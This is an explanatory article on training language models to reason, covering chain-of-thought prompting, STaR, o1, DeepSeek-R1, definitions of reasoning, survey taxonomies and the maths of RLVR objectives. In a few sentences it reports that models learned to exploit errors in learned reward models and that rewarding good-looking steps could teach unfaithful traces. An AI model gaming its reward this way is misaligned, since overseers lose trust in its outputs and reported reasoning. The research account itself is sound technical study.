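# Training Models to Reason, from Chain of Thought to Decomposed Agentic Processes

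## From prompting models to reason to training them to do it

Reasoning training changes a language model so that the intermediate steps it writes lead to a right answer more often. It grew out of a prompting technique from 2022. After 2024 it became a standard stage in building strong models for mathematics and programming, and it now extends to systems that divide a task among several model calls.

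### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. To produce text, software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. This is called sampling, and the temperature setting controls how often unlikely tokens are drawn. Because sampling is random, the same model can give different answers to the same question.

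The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for any question the model defines a probability distribution over everything it might write in reply. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution the policy, and training a policy means moving probability from some outputs to others.

A model's answer depends a good deal on what it writes first. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the model answered at once, it gave 27. When it wrote the steps first, it produced 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9. The text between the question and the answer is called the trace, or chain of thought. Writing down the 3 leaves only one easy addition for the next prediction, whereas answering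 at once requires the model to do both operations before it writes anything.

### A short history, 2022 to 2024

The idea of having models write out their steps is slightly older than the term "chain of thought". A survey, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), traces it to the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, where models wrote down intermediate computations. Wei and colleagues then showed that a large model can do this without being trained to. They put eight examples with worked steps before the question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. On single-step problems, it made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy.

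The benefit appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. In one control from the same work, the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, and in another, it wrote the steps after the answer. Neither did much better than answering directly, so extra tokens alone do not explain the gain, at least for models not trained to use the dots.

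Prompting leaves the model as it was. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used the model's own traces to change it. They started from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, well under the size at which prompting helped. The procedure is a loop:

1. Prompt the model with a few worked examples and have it write a trace and an answer for every question in a training set.
2. Keep the traces that end in the right answer and discard the rest.
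3. Fine-tune the original model on the traces that remain.
4. Use the resulting model to write the next round of traces, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

Step 3 is supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on chosen texts and adjusts the weights to make each token of those texts more probable. Questions the model never answers correctly add no training text, so the loop eventually stalls. To get past this, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for a trace that reached it, and deleted the hint from the training text.

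On CommonsenseQA, a five-way multiple-choice test, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted for reasoning traces and 60.0% when fine-tuned to answer directly. With STaR, it scored 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned GPT-3 thirty times its size. STaR also raised its score on GSM8K from 3.1% to 10.7%.

Step 2 is the weak point. With five options, a guess is right a fifth of the time whatever the trace contains, and Zelikman and colleagues give examples of traces that reach the right option simply by asserting that it has the property in question. When they sampled at a higher temperature to collect more right answers, they also collected more bad reasoning, and the models trained on it performed worse. But on questions that the model got right both before and after training, crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's trace higher. This test was preliminary and covered only 50 questions,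 and readers can find a trace convincing even if its reasoning is unsound.

STaR is close to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that score well. Zelikman and colleagues point out that STaR's filter approximates this, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it replies. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned through large-scale reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question competition exam for strong high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one sample per problem. The earlier GPT-4o averaged 12% according to the post's text and 9.3% according to its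 table. o1's accuracy rose with more training and with more computation per answer. The post did not include the algorithm, reward rule or training set, and OpenAI showed users a summary instead of the raw trace, so outsiders could not check its description of what the model had learned. OpenAI now lists o1 as deprecated.

### One update of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account four months later. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, in which a checker can decide automatically whether to accept an output. For a mathematics problem, the checker is usually an answer key plus a script that finds the final number; for a program, it is a suite of tests. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his book on post-training,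 recalls that the work that coined the term nearly used "ground truth" instead of "verifiable". "Verifiable" is broader because it also covers code, where many different programs can pass the same tests.

Lambert's example question is to find the sum of all primes below 20, which is 77. The following example shows one update on this question, using invented sampling results.

1. Sample. The current policy writes eight outputs, each a trace and an answer.
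2. Check. The script compares each final number with 77. Suppose two match. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0.
3. Compute advantages. An advantage is the weight by which training makes an output more or less likely. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, compares each reward with the others for the same question: it subtracts the group's mean (here 0.25) and divides by the standard deviation (0.43). Each right output gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
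4. Change the weights. A small step makes the tokens of the two right outputs more probable and the tokens of the six wrong ones less so, within limits that GRPO sets on how far the policy may move.

The model's weights are now slightly different, and it goes on to other questions. If all eight outputs had been right, or all eight wrong, none would have stood out from the group and the question would have contributed nothing. DeepSeek's runs used 16 outputs for each of 32 questions per step, or 512 outputs per step.

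Guo and colleagues applied this directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model with no supervised fine-tuning, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. (A base model here is the model before the reinforcement learning in question.) Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its outputs grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

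DeepSeek's reward has two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the trace between the proper tags, although the paper's introduction says the reward depends only on the first. Neither part depends on the quality of the steps. A reward that depends only on the checker's verdict on the final answer is an outcome reward, while a process reward is given for individual steps. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models of either kind for its reasoning tasks because it found that the policy learns to exploit their errors.

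Two details make the R1-Zero result harder to interpret. First, the base model's training data contained a large amount of mathematics and code, which by DeepSeek's account included many reasoning traces, and some of the web pages held answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore did not learn to write out its reasoning from scratch. Second, DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length at step 8,200, and accuracy and length both jumped there. The word "wait" had been rare and spiked after step 8,000, so it is hard to say how much of what the paper calls an "aha moment" came from the reward and how much from the longer limit. The result also comes from one run of one very large model. Most controlled experiments on such questions use open models of up to about 32 billion parameters, and it isn't obvious how far findings carry from one scale to the other.

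### Fine-tuning, distillation and the stages of DeepSeek-R1

RLVR differs from supervised fine-tuning in where the traces come from and how it treats failed attempts. Supervised fine-tuning needs a written trace for each question and raises the probability of each token in it, regardless of its source. RLVR needs only a question and a checker. The model generates its own traces, and training raises the probability of the correct ones and lowers the probability of the wrong ones. STaR falls between the two because the model writes the traces, but the loop discards the failures.

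Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. To distill reasoning, developers commonly collect traces from a strong model and use them for supervised fine-tuning of a weaker one. The weaker model may then write long, careful-looking traces without any reinforcement learning of its own. This matters when reading experiments, because a "base model" may already be distilled.

DeepSeek-R1, which the company built for general use, combines these methods. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at ordinary writing. Guo and colleagues therefore trained R1 in four stages and scored the model after each. In the table, AIME tests mathematics, and AlpacaEval 2.0 tests open-ended replies, which another model judges.

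| Model | Training that produced it | AIME 2024 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | RLVR on V3-Base | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | Supervised fine-tuning of V3-Base on thousands of readable traces | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | RLVR, plus a reward for staying in one language | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
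| R1, after stage 4 | Reinforcement learning with checkers and with models of human preference | 79.8 | 87.6 |

The traces for stage 1 came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept those with correct answers and a readable format, had another model rewrite them, and had people check the result. For stage 3, DeepSeek applied STaR's filter at a much larger scale, sampling several outputs per question from the stage 2 model and keeping only the correct ones, about 600,000. It then added about 200,000 samples of other material, such as writing and translation.

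Sources disagree about which model stage 3 starts from. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says it continues from the stage 2 model, but DeepSeek's list of training settings gives V3-Base. If DeepSeek's list is correct, what the model learned in stage 2 reached the final model only through the text of the samples it generated.

The survey attributes the order of the rewards to caution, with rule-based checks coming first and learned preference rewards added only once the reasoning is solid. Consistent with this, DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of stage 4's 1,700 steps, because longer use led the model to exploit them.

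R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME. It scored lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%), and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). The extra stages mostly made the model's output easier for people to read and use. DeepSeek also used the 800,000 samples to distil six smaller models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, by supervised fine-tuning.

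### Counting right answers

The AIME figures for R1 and R1-Zero are pass@1, the chance that a single sample is right. DeepSeek estimated it by drawing 64 samples per problem and taking the share that were correct. A second measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k samples is right. Lambert, in *Lecture 5*, gives the usual estimate from n samples of which c are correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

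Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen samples are wrong. Take the eight outputs on the primes question, two of them right:

- pass@1 = 1 − 6/8 = 0.25
- pass@2 = 1 − 15/28 ≈ 0.46
- pass@4 = 1 − 15/70 ≈ 0.79
- pass@8 = 1, since the full set contains a right answer

The same model thus looks poor or perfect on this question depending on k. Pass@1 is closer to what a user who asks once will experience. Pass@k at large k shows whether the model can produce a right answer at all, though someone still has to pick it out. Training can raise pass@1 without changing pass@k at large k if it only leads the model to produce more often a solution it could already find. A rise in pass@1 from 15.6% to 77.9% therefore doesn't show whether training made new solutions possible or only made existing ones more common.

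It also doesn't settle what happened to the steps. When Wei and colleagues read 50 traces that had reached right answers on GSM8K, 48 were sound and two were right by coincidence. On problems like those, where the answer is a number that luck rarely produces, a right answer is decent evidence of right reasoning. But the model that wrote those traces had not yet been rewarded for its answers. Under RLVR, a trace that reaches 77 by luck gets the same +1.73 as one that lists the primes and adds them correctly, and every token in it becomes more likely. If the reward depends only on the answer, what does the model learn about the reasoning?

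## What counts as reasoning, and how surveys sort the ways of training it

Whether rewarding right answers teaches a model to reason depends partly on what "reasoning" means, and researchers disagree on the definition. Three definitions from 2025 and 2026 classify the same outputs differently and imply different rewards.

### Three definitions

*Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey posted as a preprint without peer review, treats reasoning as a map from questions to answers. A reasoning task has a set of questions Q, a set of contexts C, a set of answers A, and a function that gives a valid answer for each question in its context:

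R : Q × C → A

Multi-step reasoning adds a sequence of steps s₁, …, sₙ, the last of which yields the answer:

sᵢ = f(q, c, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here q is the question, c the context and θ the model's weights. Each step depends on the question and all previous steps. The formula doesn't require the steps to be logical, although the survey describes them as "logical steps". The function f can be any procedure for producing text, and n can be 1, so an answer written all at once also fits.

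For Lawrence and Maasch (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, reasoning is a process of applying rules, whatever answer comes out. In Lawrence and Maasch's formal version, the state of the process at step t consists of beliefs Bₜ, evidence Eₜ and a set of rules. One step applies a rule r to the previous beliefs and the current evidence:

Bₜ = r(Bₜ₋₁, Eₜ)

In the previous section's example, the question is to find the sum of all primes below 20. That question is the evidence, the running total is a belief, and "add the next prime" is a rule. After 2, 3, 5 and 7, the total is 17, and applying the rule adds 11 to make 28. The system can learn its rules from data, and some rules can revise others.

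A step is valid if it comes from applying one of the rules exactly. In the paper's longer preprint, Lawrence and Maasch explain that this means "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". A valid step is also sound if the beliefs, evidence and rules are true. Validity doesn't depend on how the system picks its next rule, so a system that picked rules at random could reason validly without ever reaching a useful conclusion.

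Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, use a much less demanding standard. They understand reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that it "can, in fact, be purely behavioral". On this view, a model reasons if it imitates a person thinking aloud and the steps it writes help it make progress. It doesn't have to understand those steps, just as people often use a shortcut without grasping the principle behind it.

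Kempt and Lavie reply partly to Felin and Holweg, who argued that a system without causal expectations about the world cannot make strict deductions. They concede that simulated reasoning is brittle and that one wrong step can spoil the output, but point out that most people's everyday reasoning isn't very rigorous either.

Reasoning can also be defined as search, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) does. The paper finds the idea in John Locke, who wrote that the mind searches for intermediate ideas when it cannot compare two ideas directly. Lawrence and Maasch object that a fixed algorithm can apply rules with nothing to search for. They cite Herbert Simon, who described the same theorem-proving program as search when considering how it finds a proof and as reasoning when considering whether the proof holds.

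### Four outputs for one question

The definitions come apart on four possible outputs for the primes question, whose right answer is 77:

- Memorised answer: the training data contained this question and its answer, and the model reproduces 77.
- Wrong steps, right answer: the model lists 3, 5, 9, 11, 13, 17 and 19, which do add up to 77. It has counted 9 as prime and left out 2 and 7, and the errors cancel.
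- Slip at the end: the model lists all eight primes, adds them correctly as far as 58, then writes 58 + 19 = 76.
- No visible steps: the model has never seen the question and writes only 77.

| Output | Map to a valid answer | Exact rule application | Useful written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | Counts | Counts if recall is one of the rules | Does not count |
| Wrong steps, right answer | Counts | Unsound, perhaps also invalid | Probably counts, as brittle reasoning |
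| Slip at the end | Fails | Valid up to the last step | Counts, with a mistake |
| No visible steps | Counts, as a single step | Depends on what happened inside the model | Does not count |

Lawrence and Maasch contrast reasoning with memorisation, and they call a system that only talks like a reasoner a "reasoning zombie". But a memorised answer can meet their formal definition of reasoning, because "return 77 for this question" is a rule that a system can apply exactly. They acknowledge this with the example of a program that answers every query with "4", which meets the definition but is useless for arithmetic. They propose that researchers specify which rules a task calls for and whether those rules are sound for the purpose.

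Whether the slip counts as valid reasoning also depends on which rules one names. By the rules of arithmetic, 58 + 19 = 76 is invalid. If the rule is to draw the next token according to the model's probabilities, the software followed it perfectly. Lawrence and Maasch accept that a simple next-word predictor reasons validly by its own probability rules, even when its sentences are false. They leave open whether language models reason. Their definition can't settle this until someone names the rules, and it is hard to say which rules a network with billions of weights is applying.

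In the example with the cancelling errors, the written text isn't enough to tell whether the reasoning was valid. The model may have reasoned correctly from a bad list of primes, which would be valid but unsound. Or it may have had a correct test for primes but applied it only some of the time, which would be invalid.

Kempt and Lavie's definition has trouble with a variant of the memorised answer. If the model recites a full worked solution it has memorised, its behaviour on this question looks the same as fresh reasoning. Changing the question helps distinguish the two. For example, a model that can only recite will not find that the primes below 30 add up to 129.

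### What each definition asks of training and benchmarks

If reasoning is defined as a map to valid answers, an outcome reward is the right one to use. It correctly gives 1 to the solution with cancelling errors and 0 to the one with the slip. Benchmark accuracy then measures reasoning directly. In practice, RLVR with an answer key applies this definition, whatever the people running it believe about reasoning.

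If reasoning means applying rules exactly, the same two rewards should be swapped. The trace with the slip gets six of its seven additions right, while the other trace relies on a false claim about 9. A process reward could distinguish them. Lawrence and Maasch's model of good practice is Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check step by step.

Ordinary prose has no such checker. Another difficulty is that a process reward for written steps scores the text, while Lawrence and Maasch's definition concerns the process that produced the answer. They stress that a written trace need not match that process. Rewarding good-looking steps could therefore train a model to write them without changing the rest of its computation.

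They conclude that right answers on a benchmark cannot alone show that reasoning took place, and in their checklist they ask evaluators to measure the process as well as the output. They consider the objection that consistently high scores are all anyone needs and answer "Sometimes yes, sometimes no". A finite test can miss rare events, deliberate attacks and unfamiliar inputs, which matters in medicine or policing. This worry is reasonable, but they support it only by argument, without an experiment comparing systems that meet their standard with systems that don't.

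On Kempt and Lavie's view, training can reward answers as long as the written steps help produce them. A benchmark should then compare performance with and without the steps, as Wei and colleagues did when they replaced the steps with dots. Kempt and Lavie also say that human rankings of model outputs push models towards logically sound paths. Such rankings can't be the whole explanation, because R1-Zero learned to check and correct itself without them.

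Whether such steps help is a separate empirical question. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes one study in which cutting half of the trace barely reduced performance.

An older survey, *Beyond Accuracy* (2024), distinguishes reasoning performance, which is how well a system does on a task, from reasoning behaviour, which is what it does while working on the task, including its internal mechanisms. DeepSeek's AIME scores measure performance. Its counts of words such as "wait" are only weak evidence of behaviour, since a model can write "wait" without reconsidering anything.

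### How the surveys classify training

Surveys of the field mostly sort methods by when and where reasoning happens. For systems with several model calls, it also matters what training changed. Suppose a developer wants to answer questions about a hundred long documents and builds one of these:

- Fixed script: a program sends each document to a separate model call, and a last call combines the results. Nobody trains anything.
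- Trained readers: the program is the same, but the developer has used RLVR to improve the model that reads the documents.
- Trained divider: a model decides how to split the work and what to ask each call, and training rewards it when the final answer is right.

All three use decomposition, which means splitting a task into subtasks for separate model calls, each with its own input. The decomposition itself is learned only with the trained divider.

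*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods along two independent axes. The first, regime, is whether a method spends more computation when the model answers or trains the model beforehand. The second, architecture, is whether the system is a standalone model, a single agent that uses tools, or several agents that exchange messages. DeepSeek-R1 is a trained standalone model, while Deep Research, which OpenAI trained on tasks that need a web browser and Python, is a trained single agent.

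Because the axes are independent, the scheme includes the training of multi-agent systems, which a single list of methods could easily omit. Ke and colleagues also show how the regimes connect. Sampling many traces and keeping the best can improve an answer at inference time or supply training data, as in STaR. But the two axes alone do not distinguish the trained readers from the trained divider, because both count as trained multi-agent systems.

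The December 2025 preprint *Reasoning in Large Language Models* sorts approaches to reasoning into three families: prompting, training and multi-agent systems. Decomposition appears under prompting as least-to-most prompting, which breaks a problem into simpler subproblems. It also appears under multi-agent systems in MAKER, the survey's favoured example, which splits a task into tiny steps and has several model calls vote on each.

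The survey's training family includes no method for learning to decompose. The survey allows families to combine, so the trained readers could belong to two of them, but the model trained to divide the work doesn't clearly fit into any. This classification could easily lead someone to think that training a model and dividing the work are mutually exclusive.

This scheme also obscures differences in what the methods reward. It puts reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a model of people's preferences, in the same family as process reward models, STaR and DeepSeek-R1. The four outputs for the primes question show how different the rewards can be.

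Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) survey agentic reasoning, in which a model plans, acts through tools and responds to what comes back. They posted the survey in January 2026 and revised it in September, but it covers work only up to 2025. They distinguish three layers, namely the skills of a single agent, agents that improve through feedback and memory, and groups of agents. Across all three they separate in-context methods, which leave the weights alone, from post-training methods, which change them. Their formula for an agent's policy separates thinking from acting:

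π(zₜ, aₜ | hₜ) = π_reason(zₜ | hₜ) · π_exec(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

Given the history hₜ, the agent first produces reasoning zₜ and then an action aₜ, such as a tool call. Handing a subtask to another model call would also be an action. The formula can therefore describe a trained divider, since training can change both the agent's reasoning and which subtasks it hands out.

Liu and colleagues' section on planning is less helpful here. "Decomposition" is a heading under in-context planning, while post-training planning has one heading, on reward design and optimal control. The categories are also inconsistent in places. The survey lists Reflexion, a system that writes notes on its own errors for later attempts, under post-training planning, but elsewhere cites it as an inference-time method. Liu and colleagues come closer to the distinction when they discuss groups of agents, contrasting frameworks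 with fixed roles, such as AutoGen and CAMEL, with newer work that optimises how the agents communicate. They name scalable multi-agent training as an open problem.

Two other surveys from 2026 do not sort mainly by method. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) groups research by what it tries to explain: how training changes a model, what happens inside the model as it reasons, and what goes wrong. This grouping shows side effects that a list of methods omits. For example, the survey cites one study in which supervised fine-tuning followed by RLVR reduced hallucination, and another in which reinforcement learning often increased it even after fine-tuning.

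The surveys' categories concern a single model and its reasoning trace, so none is specifically for dividing work among model calls. Studies of a model's internals require access to its weights, so their evidence comes mainly from open models.

*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 300 papers into nine paradigms. Some are subjects, such as mathematics and code, and others are techniques, such as chain of thought, tool use and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 would fit at least four of them. The classification helps readers find work on a given kind of task, but the paradigms overlap too much for it to show what training contributed.

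The survey's list of failure modes is more useful for that. It includes spurious rationales and benchmark contamination, which correspond to the cancelling errors and the memorised answer above. Anand and colleagues conclude that reasoning in language models is "a family of scaffolded behaviors" rather than one ability, and that gains are hard to attribute because a higher score may come from the prompt, document retrieval, the checker or the structure of the benchmark.

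The same problem arises with the hundred documents. The trained divider may beat the fixed script because training made the model better at reading. To credit the gain to better division, the developer would have to run the fixed script with the same trained model and the same number of calls.

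## What the training objective rewards

An RLVR algorithm turns the checker's verdicts into a quantity that training increases. Little in the formula for this quantity concerns the reasoning steps, and several algorithms with different names use similar formulas.

### The trace as a hidden variable

Training sets for this purpose usually contain questions and answers but no traces. In statistical terms, the trace is a hidden variable (or latent variable): it affects the answer, but the data doesn't record it. If x is a question, z a trace and y an answer, the chance that the model gives y is

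p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The sum covers every trace the model might write. Each trace contributes the probability that the model writes it, multiplied by the probability that y then follows.

Here is an invented policy for the primes question, with similar traces grouped together. For simplicity, assume that the trace completely determines the answer.

| Kind of trace | Chance of writing it | Answer |
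|---|---|---|
| Sound steps | 0.06 | 77 |
| Wrong steps whose errors cancel | 0.03 | 77 |
| No steps, answer recalled | 0.01 | 77 |
| Sound steps with a slip at the end | 0.20 | 76 |
| Other mistakes | 0.70 | Various wrong numbers |

The chance of answering 77 is 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.10. Of the outputs that reach 77, 60% have sound steps, 30% have errors that cancel and 10% have no steps.

Among outputs that reach the right answer y to a question x, the share with trace z is p(z | x) · p(y | x, z) / p(y | x). A trace that ends in a guess among five options leads to the right answer only a fifth of the time, which lowers its share. Sound reasoning therefore raises a trace's share only by making the right answer more likely to follow.

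Summing over all the traces is infeasible with a real model. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) gives this as the reason for not maximising the sum directly. Practical methods use samples instead.

### Imitation, filtering and policy gradients

All the methods below adjust the weights along gradients. The gradient of an output's log-probability, written ∇ log p, is the direction in which changing the weights raises the output's probability fastest. The methods differ in which outputs they use and how heavily they count each one.

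Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning on a given trace, raises log p(z | x) + log p(y | x, z) for that trace. It works even if the model would almost never have written the trace on its own. It doesn't directly reinforce other traces that lead to the same answer.

Filtering methods such as STaR sample reasoning traces from the model and train it on those that reach the right answer. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) describes STaR as perhaps the main earlier method for filling in the hidden traces during training. The standard statistical method for problems with hidden variables is expectation-maximisation, which *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) applies to chains of thought. Expectation-maximisation alternates between estimating which traces probably led to the known answer and training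 the model on those traces.

Policy-gradient methods sample outputs from the current policy and weight each one by its advantage. The simplest, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. In its plain form, it gives accepted outputs a weight of 1 and rejected ones a weight of 0, so, like filtering, it learns only from accepted outputs. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) points out that the only remaining difference is that REINFORCE divides the summed gradients by the number of samples, while filtering divides them by the number of successes.

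Suppose the model answers a hard question correctly in one of eight tries and an easy question in seven of eight. REINFORCE gives every success a weight of 1/8, while filtering gives the single success on the hard question a weight of 1 and each success on the easy question a weight of 1/7. This difference in weighting changes what the algorithm maximises.

### What the algorithms maximise

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) works out this effect for rewards of 0 or 1. Let p be the chance that the checker accepts the model's output on a given question. Davis and Recht showed that each of these algorithms increases the average of h(p) over all questions, where h is an increasing function determined by the choice of advantage.

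The derivation starts from a fact of calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Let π be the policy, o an output, and R its reward, which is 1 if the checker accepts o and 0 otherwise. Adding up over all accepted outputs gives

∇p = average over samples of R · ∇ log π(o | x)

The right-hand side is the REINFORCE update, so REINFORCE climbs p itself:

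h(p) = p

Filtering averages over accepted outputs only. This divides the REINFORCE average by p, and ∇p / p is the gradient of the logarithm:

h(p) = log p

GRPO first subtracts the mean reward. In the idealised calculation, this doesn't change the average update, because ∇ log π averages to zero over a policy's own samples. It then divides by the standard deviation, which for a 0-or-1 reward is √(p(1 − p)). The function whose gradient is ∇p / √(p(1 − p)) is

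h(p) = 2 arcsin √p

By the chain rule, ∇h(p) = h′(p) · ∇p, so an algorithm weights a question with acceptance rate p by the derivative h′(p). The same calculation works for an algorithm that directly optimizes pass@8.

| Method | h(p) | Weight h′(p) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filtering, in the limit | log p | 1/p | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |
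| GRPO, idealised | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Pass@8 | 1 − (1 − p)⁸ | 8(1 − p)⁷ | 3.83 | 0.06 | 0.0000008 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, since a developer can rescale a whole row by changing the step size. Filtering gives the hard question nine times the weight of the easy one. GRPO gives those two questions equal weight and gives the middle question less. Pass@8 gives the middle question almost no weight, because at a 50% success rate, at least one of eight tries already succeeds 99.6% of the time.

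These weights for filtering and GRPO assume very large groups of samples. With eight samples, the formulas of Davis and Recht put filtering's weight at p = 0.1 at 5.7 instead of 10, because 43% of groups contain no success and contribute nothing. GRPO's weights become 2.33, 1.86 and 2.33. The formulas also ignore GRPO's limits on how far one update may move the policy.

The update depends on ∇p as well as the weight, and ∇p also varies by question. In a toy model where training directly adjusts the log odds of success, ∇p equals p(1 − p). REINFORCE's updates for the three questions are then 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, filtering's are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and GRPO's are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. So REINFORCE learns fastest from questions of medium difficulty, even though it weights all questions equally. No choice of h helps with a question the model never solves.

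### Is one choice of h better?

Davis and Recht see no reason "to prefer any h more than the identity", h(p) = p. With only one question, every increasing function of p ranks policies in the same order. With many questions and a model flexible enough to solve them all, every h has the same optimum, where the model always gives accepted answers. They compare choosing h to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, neither of which is best for every task.

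Tajwar and colleagues argue that log p is the principled choice. When a classifier learns from labelled images, developers normally maximise the log-probability of the right label, which is called maximum likelihood. Tajwar and colleagues see a reasoning model as the same problem with a random trace in the middle. The sampling prevents them from differentiating through the whole process, and in their view people use reinforcement learning only to get round this. Their argument rests on a series:

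log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k tries all fail, so raising log p means raising the sum of pass@1, half of pass@2, a third of pass@3, and so on. REINFORCE keeps only the first term, pass@1, and drawing more samples only reduces the noise. With filtering, each extra sample per question adds another term, so more computation brings the objective closer to the likelihood.

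MaxRL changes one line of GRPO, dividing by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. If two of eight outputs are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +3 and each wrong one −1, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO. If seven are correct, the advantages are +0.14 and −1, compared with +0.38 and −2.65 under GRPO.

The argument from principle is strongest when a question has one right answer. For the primes question, p is the probability that the model gives the correct answer, 77, so log p is a likelihood in the usual sense. When a test suite accepts many different programs, there is no single observed answer whose likelihood we could maximise. Davis and Recht make this point and compare log p in that case to a classification problem with several correct labels.

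The experiments give a more practical reason to prefer log p. Tajwar and colleagues first used an image classifier, for which they could compute the exact likelihood. Given enough samples, MaxRL closely followed ordinary maximum-likelihood training, while REINFORCE barely improved from its low starting accuracy. They then trained a model of about 3 million parameters to solve mazes, and MaxRL with four samples per maze did better than a REINFORCE-type method with 128.

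They also trained Qwen3 base models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four test sets, and its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the base model's in seven of eight comparisons. Models trained with GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as those trained with MaxRL to find a right answer, assuming a perfect checker to identify it.

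This is consistent with Davis and Recht, who accept that h may affect how training proceeds even if the optimum is the same. Real training stops well short of that optimum, so how it proceeds affects the result. But the comparisons come from MaxRL's developers, and the largest model has 4 billion parameters.

Emphasising hard questions can also backfire, because the model uses the same parameters for every question. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) constructs a toy case with an easy question at p = 0.86 and a hard one at p = 0.10, where the updates that help each are almost exactly opposed. Training on pass@10 gives nearly all the weight to the hard question, so one step raises pass@10 but lowers pass@1.

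Researchers haven't settled on an h, and other proposals adjust the weights in different ways. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) adds a temperature setting that moves between REINFORCE's equal weights and weights close to 1/p. *CurveRL* (2026) sets the weights from the distribution of success rates across questions. *SERA* (2026) keeps the log objective but gives hard questions more samples, because MaxRL with a fixed number of samples per question still underweights them relative to the true likelihood.

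### The penalty for leaving the base model

The objectives so far depend only on p, so they don't distinguish between policies that succeed equally often. A policy that always writes the same accepted trace scores as well as one that uses a hundred different ones. Many training recipes, including GRPO in its original form, add a penalty for moving away from the base model:

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ base model)

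KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable an output has become, averaged over outputs sampled from the new policy. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives exact formulas for the best policy under this objective. All accepted outputs earn the same reward, so shifting probability from one accepted output to another can only add to the penalty. The same holds among rejected outputs. The best policy therefore keeps the base model's proportions within each group and only moves probability from the rejected group to the accepted one. It multiplies the odds of acceptance by exp(1/β):

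p* / (1 − p*) = exp(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

For the invented policy, p = 0.1, so the odds are 1/9. With β = 0.5, the factor is exp(2) ≈ 7.39, which raises the odds to about 0.82 and the chance of acceptance to about 0.45.

| Kind of trace | Base model | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Limit as β approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound steps | 6% | 27% | 60% |
| Wrong steps whose errors cancel | 3% | 14% | 30% |
| No steps, answer recalled | 1% | 5% | 10% |
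| Sound steps with a slip at the end | 20% | 12% | 0% |
| Other mistakes | 70% | 43% | 0% |

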